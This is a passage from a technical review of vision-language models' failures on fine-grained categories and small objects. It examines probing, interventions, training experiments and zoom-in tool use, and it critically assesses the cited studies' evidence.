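Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure by a mismatch between the ways in which image and text models arrange concepts. To measure it, they take two photographs with their captions, and compare the cosine similarity of the images' features with that of the captions' features. Over many pairs, the mismatch is

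√(average of (similarity of the images − similarity of the captions)²)

Two text models differed by 0.05 on this measure, two image models by 1.3 times as much, and an image model and a text model by 3.3 times as much. In one example, a picture of a street with red buses and a picture of an old building with a spire had an image similarity of 0.96 but a caption similarity of 0.44. The team argues that larger models will not remove this mismatch because it comes from the different information in pictures and words.

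They also argue that no linear map can carry concepts from one kind of model to the other, partly because analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" hold much more often in text models than in image models. But by their own theorem, a linear map from image features to text features exists if every linear relation among the image features also holds among the text features, even if the text features have additional relations. The missing analogies are therefore evidence against an exact linear map from text to images. A vision-language model needs a map from images to text, and an approximate one may be enough.

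The team also trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their vision encoders. Models scored higher on MMVP and three other tests of simple visual failures when their encoders arranged concepts more similarly to the language model. On two reasoning tests, the correlation between this similarity and the scores was close to zero. But other people had retrained 26 of the encoders, many for narrow tasks such as spotting watermarks or deepfakes, and the retraining may have damaged their features in other ways. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that better alignment between the encoder and the language model would reduce the failures.

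The removal experiment is the most useful part of the study for confused categories because it confirms by intervention what the name counts had suggested. A model can have a category's features and its name and still need paired examples to connect them. The training data of current commercial models probably includes common animals but may lack some rare species.

### Probes and answers on fine-grained categories

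Yu and colleagues used the collections in FG-BMK to compare probes with answers on narrower categories. Each cell below gives the model's score on four-option questions, followed by the accuracy of a linear probe on its visual features.

| Collection | Categories | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 58.8 / 62.5 | 94.8 / 62.1 | 92.3 / 55.7 |
| Dogs | 120 | 68.8 / 80.7 | 96.7 / 79.1 | 96.3 / 77.3 |
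| Skin conditions | 48 | 41.8 / 81.3 | 60.8 / 70.9 | 66.5 / 72.5 |
| Aircraft seen from above | 27 | 60.3 / 94.8 | 70.1 / 93.2 | 71.3 / 96.0 |

They conclude that visual features are an important limit for ordinary aircraft and dogs, where the two Qwen models' probes score lower than the models' answers. For skin conditions and aerial images, where the probes score higher than the answers, they conclude that the models fail to connect good features to the right concepts. They suspect that these concepts are rare in the training data.

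The two numbers in a cell are hard to compare because the probe is trained on labels and must choose among all the categories, while the answer only requires picking the best of four options. Suppose a probe names 62% of the aircraft correctly among 100 categories and, for the rest, ranks two wrong categories above the right one. If the three wrong options are chosen at random, there is a 94% chance that they include neither of those two, so the same probe would score about 98% on four-option questions. Yu and colleagues took their wrong options from the same parent group, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a probe score of 62% does not conflict with 95% on four-option questions, and it is poor evidence that the features are too weak.

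Strongly blurring the bird photographs lowered InternVL3's probe accuracy from 69.4% to 40.0%, but it lowered the model's multiple-choice score only from 61.2% to 55.5% and hardly changed its yes-or-no score. The probe has to choose among 200 birds, which requires detail that a question with four options often does not.

The probe's lead is more convincing for the aerial images because the probe had to choose among more options than the model did. Correcting for guessing lowers Qwen3-VL's score from 71.3% to about 62%, while its probe got 96.0% right among 27 categories. The labels may explain part of this lead. A probe can also use anything that correlates with a label, such as the type of airfield in the background.

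Comparing models within one column of results avoids both problems, because every model takes the same test. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL had almost equal probe scores on ordinary aircraft, but their answer scores differed by 36 points. On skin conditions, LLaVA-1.5 had the best features of the three models but gave the worst answers. Differences in how well the encoders separate the categories therefore cannot explain why the newer models answer better. The newer models must have learned to use their features more, or learned more of the category names.

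### Drawing a category from its name

Some recent models can both interpret and generate images. Yu and colleagues used three of these to test whether a model connects a narrow category's name to its appearance. They asked each model to draw the categories by name, then used linear probes to check whether the drawings looked like the right category. The table shows probe accuracy on real photographs and on the models' own drawings.

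| Model | Birds | Aircraft | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 86.0 → 64.9 | 62.8 → 27.0 | 99.3 → 81.1 |
| BAGEL | 82.4 → 36.6 | 53.7 → 13.3 | 99.0 → 65.8 |
| BLIP3-o | 85.8 → 65.3 | 79.5 → 36.4 | 99.6 → 85.5 |

These figures come from the paper's table; its running text gives different figures for BLIP3-o. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model can have features that separate the categories yet fail to connect each category's name to what it refers to. Their examples include drawings of a black-footed albatross and a Boeing 707-320 that lack the defining characteristics.

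Drawing a bird takes more than recognizing it, though. A model may link the name "black-footed albatross" to the right features and still draw the bill badly. Generated images can also differ from photographs in ways that cause a probe to misclassify them. BAGEL's features separated real birds almost as well as the other two models' did, yet its drawings scored nearly 30 points lower. Either weak links between the features and the names or poor drawing could produce that result.

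### Matching without labels

Another kind of test needs no trained probe and evaluates the features on the same few options the model chooses from. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) used six visual tasks. In one, the model sees an image with a marked point, such as a spot on an animal, and a second image with four lettered points. It has to say which of the four corresponds to the marked one. To test the features, the researchers choose the lettered point whose features are most similar to those at the marked point.

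Fu and colleagues found that the models' answers were often no better than chance and resembled those of models that could not see the image, even though features from the original models' vision encoders could solve the tasks. When they repeated the comparison at every layer of the language model, accuracy stayed close to the encoder's, so the language model retained the information. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual features.

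The features still have one advantage in this test, because the researchers tell the program which patches to compare, while the model has to find the lettered points itself.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that the gap arises because the models turn what they see into words and compare the words, which fails when a thing has no name. They separated points on objects that have a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, from points that don't, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. They also compared familiar shapes with computer-generated squiggles, and celebrities with unknown faces. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 25%.

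| What the model has to match | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning in words | Comparison of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Faces the model recognizes | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The last column uses whichever layer worked best, so it slightly overstates how well the features perform. The shapes support the explanation most clearly. Direct answers scored 43 points lower on squiggles than on familiar shapes, while the features scored only 14 points lower. Reasoning in words made the squiggle score worse, because the model generated false descriptions that led it to wrong answers. The faces support the explanation much less. Direct answers scored 18 points lower on unknown faces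 than on known ones and the features 19 points lower, so this model's encoder may simply be worse at separating unknown faces.

Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the language model's final step to an earlier layer to show which word that layer would produce. For a picture of a star, the middle layers of Gemma3-12B produced unrelated words. Later layers produced "triangle" and "pointed", and by about layer 34 the word was "star". For a squiggle, the lens gave "legs".

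The team then taught two smaller models made-up names for the squiggles. The training questions showed one image at a time, so the models never practised matching shapes between images. Qwen3-VL-2B's matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words such as "cup", to 70.2% with human names and to 62.8% with random strings. Gemma3-4B also improved with all three kinds of name, but most with random strings, which raised its accuracy from 30.5% to 65.1%. After this training, the models' written reasoning often shows them matching the names alone. In one example, a model calls both the marked shape and option D a brick.

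Models can also learn to match shapes without being taught names for them. After training on 1,000 pairs of images in which it had to match squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B correctly matched 98.7% of new ones. It also matched 99.4% of simple mazes and 62.8% of the most complex ones, though this training included no mazes. It was more accurate than the model that had learned ordinary names, even though the words that the logit lens found for different shapes overlapped more. It had apparently learned to compare the shapes directly.

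These tasks involve matching, so they are only indirect evidence about naming a species. But they suggest how a model could miss the difference between two albatrosses even when its encoder separates them. If the model turns both into the word "albatross", it can't use the difference in any later reasoning in words.

### Whether the answer depends on what a layer holds

Information that a probe or logit lens reads from a layer may play no part in the model's answer. Researchers test whether it does by changing the internal features and observing whether the answer changes. Genpei Zhang (2026) did this in *Encoded but Disconnected* with LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, using yes-or-no questions from POPE about whether an object is present.

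The logit lens found the right answer in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. The share was only 29.5% for LLaVA's errors on MMVP, which is consistent with the encoder having already lost the relevant information on those image pairs.

Zhang then copied the internal state at these layers from a question the model had answered correctly into one it had answered wrongly. Copying a whole layer's state at one position corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the answer that can be read from the middle layers does not cause the model's final answer.

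The design of the test weakens that conclusion. Zhang used only pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, so that the copied state could not simply supply the right answer. But on a yes-or-no question, this means the copied state comes from a run with the same answer as the error. If the model wrongly said "no", the state comes from a question where "no" was right, so the answer would be expected to stay "no" even if the middle layers did control it.

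The middle layers may also favour "yes" whatever the image shows. When the model wrongly answered "no", the lens found "yes" in those layers 95 to 100% of the time. When the model wrongly answered "yes", the lens found "no" less than 5% of the time. Such a bias would look like hidden knowledge whenever "yes" is correct.

Another of Zhang's experiments fits this reading. Adding LLaVA's layer 12 prediction to its final prediction corrected 122 of the 142 wrong "no" answers for which the lens had found "yes", but also six of the seven for which it had not. The addition corrected none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. Zhang reports that applying such a change to every question does not raise overall accuracy.

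Copying the output of a single attention head (a part of a layer that computes its own attention weights) had a clear effect in only one case. Copying the output of one head in layer 20 of InternVL3 corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a repeat on other questions. In the repeat, copying a neighbouring head's output corrected none, but adding random noise of the same strength corrected seven, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model at that point. The layer 20 head's output did not contain the words "yes" or "no", and 96% of its attention went to its own position.

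Other interventions do change answers. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, a study presented at ICML, identified directions in the features of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models that represent visual concepts. Shifting the features along one of these directions could make a model report a red flower as blue. Particular errors were more frequent when the directions for different concepts overlapped more. This overlap could plausibly cause models to confuse similar categories.

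Changing these directions can change the answer, but this does not show that it can correct errors. Two methods described earlier provide better evidence that models can use information they already encode: the highlighting in *Seeing but Not Believing*, which improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models, and the reuse of cached tokens.

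## Training experiments on data, encoders and alignment

Changing a finished model's features can show which of them affect an answer, but not why the model learned them. To find that out, researchers can run a training experiment, in which they train the same model twice with one part of the training setup changed, such as the encoder or the captions, and compare the scores. If everything else stayed the same, the change probably caused the difference. Gideoni and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they removed zebras and pizzas from LLaVA's training data.

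The results of these experiments apply most directly to the training recipes that produced them. A frontier model costs too much to train dozens of times, so the experiments mostly use open models with two to eight billion parameters and fairly little data. A change that teaches such a model something new may add nothing to a model that has already learned it from far more data. Small differences in score can also arise by chance, since two runs of the same recipe rarely score exactly the same.

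### Fifteen models and their encoders

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) report the broadest set of training experiments on similar categories in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*. They first tested 15 existing models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ImageNet, flowers, pet breeds and dishes. Each question had five options, so a random guess was right 20% of the time. The four wrong options were the names that a separate CLIP-type encoder scored as most similar to the photograph, which kept the questions hard. CLIP named 75.2% of the flowers correctly when choosing among all 102 names and only 78.3% when choosing among five.

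Most models did much worse than their own encoders. Molmo, an open model from 2024, scored 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7%. The best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%, only 4.6 points below its encoder, so a large gap is not inevitable.

Performance on general benchmarks predicted fine-grained scores poorly. CogVLM and LLaVA-NeXT-13B both averaged about 48% on eight general benchmarks, but CogVLM scored 77.3% on the fine-grained questions and LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored 58.1%.

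### Changing one part at a time

Ghosh and colleagues then trained 22 models of their own, nearly all with LLaVA-1.5's two-stage recipe. A model first learns from pairs of images and captions (pretraining), then learns to answer questions (instruction tuning). The encoder stayed frozen in both stages, and in most runs pretraining changed only the connector.

The table compares pairs of models that differ in a single part and gives the average change in percentage points. The last column covers three general benchmarks.

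| Change | Pairs | ImageNet | Flowers | Pets | Food | Fine-grained average | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model: Vicuna to Qwen2 | 6 | +5.1 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +12.5 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| Encoder: CLIP to DFN-CLIP, with pretraining | 5 | +3.8 | +5.4 | +3.6 | +5.1 | +4.5 | +1.2 |
| Encoder: CLIP to DFN-CLIP, without pretraining | 4 | +0.8 | +5.5 | +3.0 | +1.9 | +2.8 | −2.5 |
| Training the language model during pretraining | 2 | +3.6 | +6.4 | +7.9 | +4.3 | +5.5 | +0.2 |

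Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a better language model raises fine-grained and general scores about equally. This holds for the averages, but the fine-grained gain comes mostly from pets and food, and on flowers Qwen2 did no better than the older Vicuna. The encoder was not the main obstacle on flowers either, since CLIP alone scored 78.3% on those questions, while the study's copy of LLaVA-1.5, which contains the same CLIP encoder, scored 50.0%. It seems that the model fails to connect the features of flowers to their names, and that a generally better language model does not fix this.

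DFN-CLIP, the better encoder, helped with all four collections. It is larger than CLIP, receives slightly larger images (378 pixels a side instead of 336) and was trained on different data, so we cannot tell from the experiment which difference mattered. Ghosh and colleagues say that a better encoder helps only after pretraining has integrated it. Their results support this for general questions but less clearly for fine-grained ones. With Qwen2 as the language model, DFN-CLIP added 5.4 points to the fine-grained score without any pretraining and 5.0 points after pretraining on LLaVA's captions.

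A larger encoder is not necessarily better. Yu and colleagues compared published encoders by training classifiers on their features. Going from the base to the large version of DINOv2 added 0.6 points on average, and going on to the giant version added another 0.3. The base version of DINOv2 also beat the larger BEiT3 encoder by 8 points on birds and 9 on dogs. They credit DINOv2's training objective, which draws the features of related images together and pushes others apart, whereas BEiT3 learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. But the two encoders also learned from different data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a training experiment.

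The effect of pretraining can depend heavily on the language model. When Ghosh and colleagues trained only the connector on captions, fine-grained scores rose by an average of 6.1 points for models with Vicuna but only 0.4 for models with Qwen2. Extrapolating from Vicuna alone would have greatly overestimated the gain for Qwen2, and both models differ much more from a frontier model than from each other.

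Training the language model as well during the last 80% of pretraining added 5.5 points on fine-grained questions and almost nothing on general ones. This result comes from two pairs of models, but the gains were similar in both (5.4 and 5.7).

### What remains unexplained

Together, the changes raised the fine-grained score from 52.8% to 73.4%. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

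| Model | Fine-grained | General |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna and CLIP, no pretraining | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Connector pretrained on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2 as the language model | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| DFN-CLIP as the encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Language model also trained during pretraining | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| For comparison: Qwen2-VL before instruction tuning, then tuned on LLaVA's data | 85.5% | 61.1% |
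| For comparison: finished Qwen2-VL | 87.9% | 62.4% |

Qwen2-VL has the same encoder and language model as the 73.4% model, and its instruction data accounts for only 2.4 points of its lead. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 12 points to the amount of pretraining data. Qwen2-VL learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, while their models learned from fewer than a million image-caption pairs, or 200 to 400 million tokens.

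This is plausible, but they did not vary the amount of data. Qwen2-VL also has a different architecture, and according to Yu and colleagues, early pretraining in the Qwen-VL series trains the visual components too. The remaining gap does fit a shortage of examples. The 73.4% model trailed the finished Qwen2-VL by about 22 points on flowers and 24 on pets, but only 6 or 7 on food and ImageNet. Names of dog breeds and garden flowers are probably rarer in a small set of web captions than names of dishes and everyday objects.

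### How specific the paired text must be

Ghosh and colleagues also compared captions from the web with captions from PixMo, which come from people who described each picture aloud. The web captions average 10 words (one is "front panel bracket cover for suzuki"), and the PixMo captions average 169. The longer captions lowered fine-grained scores by 1.6 points and raised general scores by 0.4. Three models with the same listed recipe scored between 57.9% and 59.3%, so these differences are small and show no clear benefit from longer captions.

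An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests why. They trained LLaVA's connector on three kinds of text: the standard captions, long rewritten captions, and text that names the fine-grained category. They then trained linear probes on the features before and after the connector. The table shows the probes' accuracy.

| Collection | Before the connector | Standard captions | Long captions | Category names |
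|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79.8% | 73.2% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Dogs | 81.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 80.7% |
| Cars | 87.6% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Food | 94.3% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Clothes | 69.9% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 67.8% |

With standard captions, the connector made the categories harder to separate in every collection, by 3.4 points on average. The caption "bird" doesn't train the connector to distinguish two species of albatross. Captions that named the category recovered 1.5 of the 3.4 points, while long captions recovered only 0.3. A long caption can describe the beach, the sky and the bird's pose without naming the species.

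Specific text reduced the harm but removed it completely only for food. Yu and colleagues suggest that the remaining harm occurs because fitting image features into a space arranged for words distorts them.

The loss had little effect on the final answers. After further training on the category names, the standard LLaVA named 85.6% of the birds, more than the probe could identify even before the connector. The version aligned with category names reached 86.3%, and its gains on dogs, cars and food were also between 0.5 and 1.2 points. Long captions added at most 0.3 points on birds, dogs and cars, but 1.7 points on POPE, which tests whether an object is present. Category names added only 0.3 points on POPE, so the best text for alignment depends on the task.

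### Teaching names without losing other skills

LLaVA recognized some bird species much better than others. After Yu and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of images and questions for every species, it did well on all of them. They take this as evidence that uneven training caused the uneven scores. Since the species names were almost absent from LLaVA's image training, they trace the unevenness mainly to what the language model had learned from text. The experiment shows that LLaVA could learn every species, but it is weaker evidence about the original cause, because training on every name would probably have raised the low scores even with unequal numbers of images and questions.

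Training on names alone has a drawback, as Zhang, Unell and colleagues had found with ImageNet labels. Yu and colleagues compared ways of adding fine-grained data to an InternVL model. The table gives averages for their six general tests, which include charts, documents and mathematics, and for their six fine-grained collections.

| Instruction tuning | General average | Fine-grained average |
|---|---|---|
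| General data only | 45.9% | not reported |
| General data, then fine-grained data | 33.6% | 85.8% |
| Both mixed in equal parts | 45.3% | 85.4% |
| Fine-grained data only | not reported | 86.1% |

Training on mixed data preserved nearly all of the model's general ability and barely lowered its score on the fine-grained questions. When the last stage of training used only fine-grained data, the score on document questions fell from 42.4% to 20.4%. The table doesn't include a fine-grained score for the first model, so the gain from the extra data is unknown. The experiment also did not test a second round of training on mixed data, which would be the practical option for someone adapting a finished model.

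### Training on look-alikes

Ordinary training shows a model one photograph and one name at a time. Several methods instead make it compare categories that it might confuse.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Boosting the Power of Fine-Grained Visual Recognition*, started from Idefics2, an open model with eight billion parameters. A linear probe on its last layer identified 95.0% of pet breeds, close to the 95.3% identified by a probe on its encoder's features. They concluded that the model had the visual information but did not match it to the names, so they used written descriptions to link the two. They trained their model, Finedefics, in two stages.

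1. A language model lists useful attributes for a type of object, such as wing shape for aircraft. A second model reports these attributes for each photograph, and a language model turns the results into a short description. Training then draws the features of the photograph, its description and its category name together. It also pushes them away from the descriptions and names of the three most similar wrong categories.
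2. The model practises naming the objects, with and without answer options.

Across six collections, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 66.0% to 76.8%. On birds it rose from 47.2% to 57.6%, and on flowers from 72.8% to 89.9%. The next table shows how much each part contributed.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Second stage only | 76.1% |
| Both stages, without descriptions | 72.7% |
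| Both stages, with random wrong categories | 74.3% |
| Both stages, with descriptions and similar wrong categories | 76.8% |

Practice in naming produced 10.2 points of the 10.9-point gain, and comparing look-alikes added only 0.7. Two weaker versions of the first stage did worse than no first stage. The choice of wrong categories clearly matters. Finedefics also became slightly worse at recognizing common objects, and its average on three harder variants of ImageNet fell from 80.4% to 78.4%.

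A newer method, *C2FT* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026), chooses the look-alikes based on the model's own mistakes. After each pass through the training data, a program finds the categories whose names are closest to the model's wrong answers. From these categories, it keeps photographs for which the model rates the photograph's correct name and the original photograph's correct name as about equally likely. The model then receives the original photograph, the look-alikes and further examples of the correct category together, in random order, and has to answer for each one. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

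| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | C2FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 47.6% | 84.5% | 89.4% |
| Pets | 59.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| Cars | 63.9% | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| Landmarks | 53.5% | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| TallyQA (counting) | 59.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GQA (everyday photographs) | 61.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Average | 57.7% | 79.1% | 83.0% |

Ordinary training again produced most of the gain, 21.4 of 25.3 points. The other 3.9 points seem to depend on the look-alikes. When He, Cui and colleagues replaced them with random photographs, the model scored 81.3% on landmarks and 65.1% on GQA, slightly below ordinary training, so showing the model several images at once was not enough. Among the landmarks, the gains were largest for temples (12 points) and canals (11), whose features overlapped heavily, and zero for factories, whose features were spread out.

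*FINER* (2026) applies the idea to attributes. A language model changes one detail in a phrase from a caption, for example turning "a car with a chrome bumper" into "a car with a yellow bumper". The vision-language model then learns to prefer the answer that fits the picture, even when the question contains the false detail. This training targets the same weakness that FG-BMK tests with false hints.

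Other methods train the model to compare categories in words. *Fine-R1* (2026) teaches it to describe the object, list the categories it might be and compare them before choosing. But *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) found that written reasoning can lower accuracy on similar categories, mainly because of its length. It therefore proposes ReFine-RFT, which limits the length of the reasoning during training. The two approaches are compatible if the benefit comes from briefly comparing likely categories rather than from long, open-ended description.

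Finedefics was trained and tested on the same categories. Its gains show that a model can learn to recognise 200 kinds of bird from labelled photographs, but they are little evidence of how it would do on a bird outside that list. He, Li and colleagues expect Finedefics to have difficulty learning new categories.

### Training on small objects

For small objects, Han and colleagues built SOU-Train, a set of 11,226 examples made from the same kinds of driving, aerial and underwater images as SOUBench, and trained Qwen3-VL-2B on it. The last column shows the gains as numbers of questions.

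| Test images | Before | After | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 42.4% | 44.1% | 110 of 6,432 |
| Aerial, VisDrone | 41.0% | 42.0% | 32 of 3,084 |
| Aerial, AI-TOD | 55.5% | 56.3% | 19 of 2,460 |
| Aerial, SODA-A | 42.1% | 43.3% | 23 of 1,968 |
| Underwater | 53.5% | 54.7% | 54 of 4,260 |

Han and colleagues summarize the gains as 1.7 points for driving images, 1.2 for aerial and 1.3 for underwater. The aerial figure is for SODA-A, which had the largest gain of the three aerial collections, and the average over all aerial questions is about 1.0. They also set the number of training passes separately for each collection. They used nine for driving images and three for underwater images, which scored best in their own comparison. If that comparison used the test questions, the true gains are smaller still.

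The experiment is too weak to rule out a lack of small objects in the training data as the problem, partly because the training text differs so much from the test. Each training example pairs a request to describe the small objects with a templated answer that lists the kinds of object, their total number and which one is topmost. The test uses multiple-choice questions. Some of these are about an object's coordinates, but the published sample training answers contain no coordinate values. After training, the model still got only 18.4% of the location questions on driving images right, below the 25% expected from guessing.

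The training was also light, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. But Finedefics gained 10.9 points with a version of the same method at the same rank of 8, a setting that limits how much the added weights can change the model. Light training can therefore teach names to a model that already has the visual features. It may be much less effective when the model has to extract finer detail from a few visual tokens, or when that detail never reaches the model. Han and colleagues limited images to about 4.2 megapixels, so in the largest SODA-A image, a 32-pixel object shrank to about 18 pixels.

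It is also uncertain whether the model improved at seeing small objects. After training only on underwater images, it gained 0.6 points on driving images, a third of what it gained from training on driving images. Han and colleagues attribute this gain to a general skill with small objects that carries over between scenes, but the model may equally have become used to lists of categories and counts. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model on the same number of descriptions of large objects and give both copies the same test.

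## Models that zoom in for themselves

A model can learn to go back to the original image for detail that was lost when the image was shrunk. After viewing the whole image, it writes a command with the coordinates of a region, and a program crops that region from the original, enlarges it and returns it. The model then either answers or requests another region, up to a set number of crops.

The loop works only if the model can pick a promising region from the shrunken view. That is often possible because finding an object takes less detail than recognizing it. Ge and colleagues cite a result that locating a region tolerates several times more token compression than identifying what is in it.

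### From guided search to reinforcement learning

V*, the search method that Wu and Xie (2023) published with the benchmark of the same name, splits the work between two models built on LLaVA.

1. A question-answering model receives the image at 224 by 224 pixels. If it cannot answer, it lists the objects it needs to see.
2. A search model tries to locate each object. If its confidence is low, it makes a heat map of likely places and uses that to direct the search. When no place stands out, it turns to the language model's general knowledge of where such things are found.
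3. The question-answering model receives the crops and their coordinates, together with the question and the whole image.

Wu and Xie trained the first model partly on 100,000 questions about objects that were absent or smaller than 20 by 20 pixels. The correct reply was to say that it could not answer and to list the missing objects. If the search for an object fails, the system records that the object does not exist in the image, which is false when the search merely missed it.

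ZoomEye needs no extra training. It treats the picture as a tree, with the whole image at the root and smaller regions on the branches, and the model searches from the root down. The search is thorough but slow, averaging 13.5 turns and 10.2 seconds per question on HR-Bench 4K, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues.

Models from 2025 are trained with reinforcement learning to choose their own crops. The model makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The table compares three of these models. The last column comes from *When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran the released versions.

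| Model | Training before reinforcement learning | Reward | Crops per V* question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | None | Based on the final answer | 0.91 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 8,400 example searches written by a language model | Final answer, plus a "curiosity" bonus for trying visual operations | 0.95 |
| Mini-o3 | Example searches that include trial and error | Final answer, judged by a language model | 2.50 |

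None of these rewards depends on whether a particular crop helped. A model that answers correctly gets the same reward whether it zoomed in on the target or on an empty patch of sky.

### ZoomLynx

ZoomLynx is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B that can zoom in up to three times per question. Wei, Shi and colleagues trained it on more than 237,000 examples. Some show the model answering directly, zooming once, combining several regions, or declining to answer. Others start from one of the model's own failed crops. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, continues from there, and ZoomLynx learns only from the corrected continuation.

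They then trained one version of this model further on 17,000 pairs of better and worse responses. They trained another version from the same model using reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for each zoom. Every model in the table has the same zoom tool. The last four rows show results on Aperture-580, their own benchmark.

| Result, in percent | Before training | After the examples | Plus response pairs | Plus reinforcement learning |
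|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* accuracy | 80.1 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| ZoomBench accuracy | 47.1 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Aperture-580 accuracy | 60.9 | 71.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| Zoomed when it could have answered directly | 75.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 20.4 |
| Zoomed when it needed to | 83.2 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 83.1 |
| Declined unanswerable questions | 70.3 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 59.5 |

The examples produced nearly all of the improvement. Reinforcement learning further reduced needless zooms, but the model also zoomed less often when it needed to and invented more answers. Wei, Shi and colleagues suggest that the model abstained less because the reinforcement learning stage included no unanswerable questions.

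In a test of recovery, models were forced to start with a bad crop on 150 Aperture-580 questions. The untrained model then found the right region and answered correctly in 40.7% of cases, and the model trained on examples did so in 56.0%. On ZoomBench the rate rose only from 28.7% to 36.0%, so a bad first crop remains a serious problem even after training aimed at it.

These comparisons measure what the training adds for a model that already has the tool. The training may also have improved the model's answers from the whole image, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better zooming.

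### Steering a frozen model with four tokens

Wang, Liu and colleagues left the weights of Gemma 4 unchanged and trained only four extra tokens, which they placed in front of the image. Each token is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word. For the smaller Gemma model, each list has 2,560 numbers, for a total of 10,240. People wrote 140 of the 1,400 example searches in the training set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the rest in the same format.

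The tokens lead the model through three steps. It proposes all its crops at once by writing a short program, inspects each crop separately, and combines the findings into one answer. The crops do not depend on each other, so the model can inspect them in parallel.

The frozen Gemma-4-4B scored 15.4 points higher on V* and about 12 points higher on each version of HR-Bench than when it answered directly. On the hardest counting images in UNICBench, its accuracy rose from 9.9% to 64.5%. Written instructions for the same three steps instead lowered its V* score from 76.6% to 32.1%. The team describes only one such prompt, and a score that low suggests that the model often failed to carry out the steps at all.

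Another test shows that much of the counting gain comes from the crops themselves. Four models without extra tokens, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, all reached about 65% on the hard images when given the proposed crops. Gemini had scored 15.8% without them. For dense crowds, the proposed crops can be a plain grid, so much of this gain probably comes from having fewer objects to count in each call.

The WaldoBench score rose from zero with the frozen Gemma-4-26B to 53.0%, but comparing that result with Claude's and GPT's is less reliable. The team says it sharpened the test pictures with super-resolution, while the other models' scores come from the public leaderboard, so the inputs may have differed.

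### Better eyesight or better zooming

A model that practises zooming also practises answering detailed questions, and that alone could raise its score. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two effects. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool and a reward for correct answers only, and tested 21 stages of each training run on six benchmarks, with and without the tool. The improvement then divides exactly:

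improvement with the tool = improvement without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

Changes in the tool's advantage made up only 30% of the total absolute change over the whole run for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, which could already zoom, the advantage shrank because its answers without the tool improved faster than its answers with it.

As a control, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Training with crops was therefore unnecessary for the improvement in visual perception.

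Most of what the models learned about the tool was how to keep it from lowering their accuracy. A crop can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and even describing the tool in the prompt can distract a model. When Ma and colleagues included the description but blocked the tool, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. During training, spoiled answers became rarer, while the number of errors corrected by zooming levelled off or declined.

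Part of that levelling off is unavoidable, because as a model's own vision improves, the tool has fewer errors left to fix, and those are harder. Ma and colleagues checked this by tracking the questions each model had failed at the start. As training went on, the models answered more of these questions by zooming, but they improved little on the ones they still could not answer without zooming.

### Whether a crop was needed and used

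In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested trained models by replacing every crop with one from a random part of the same image. The table shows the models' accuracy on V*.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
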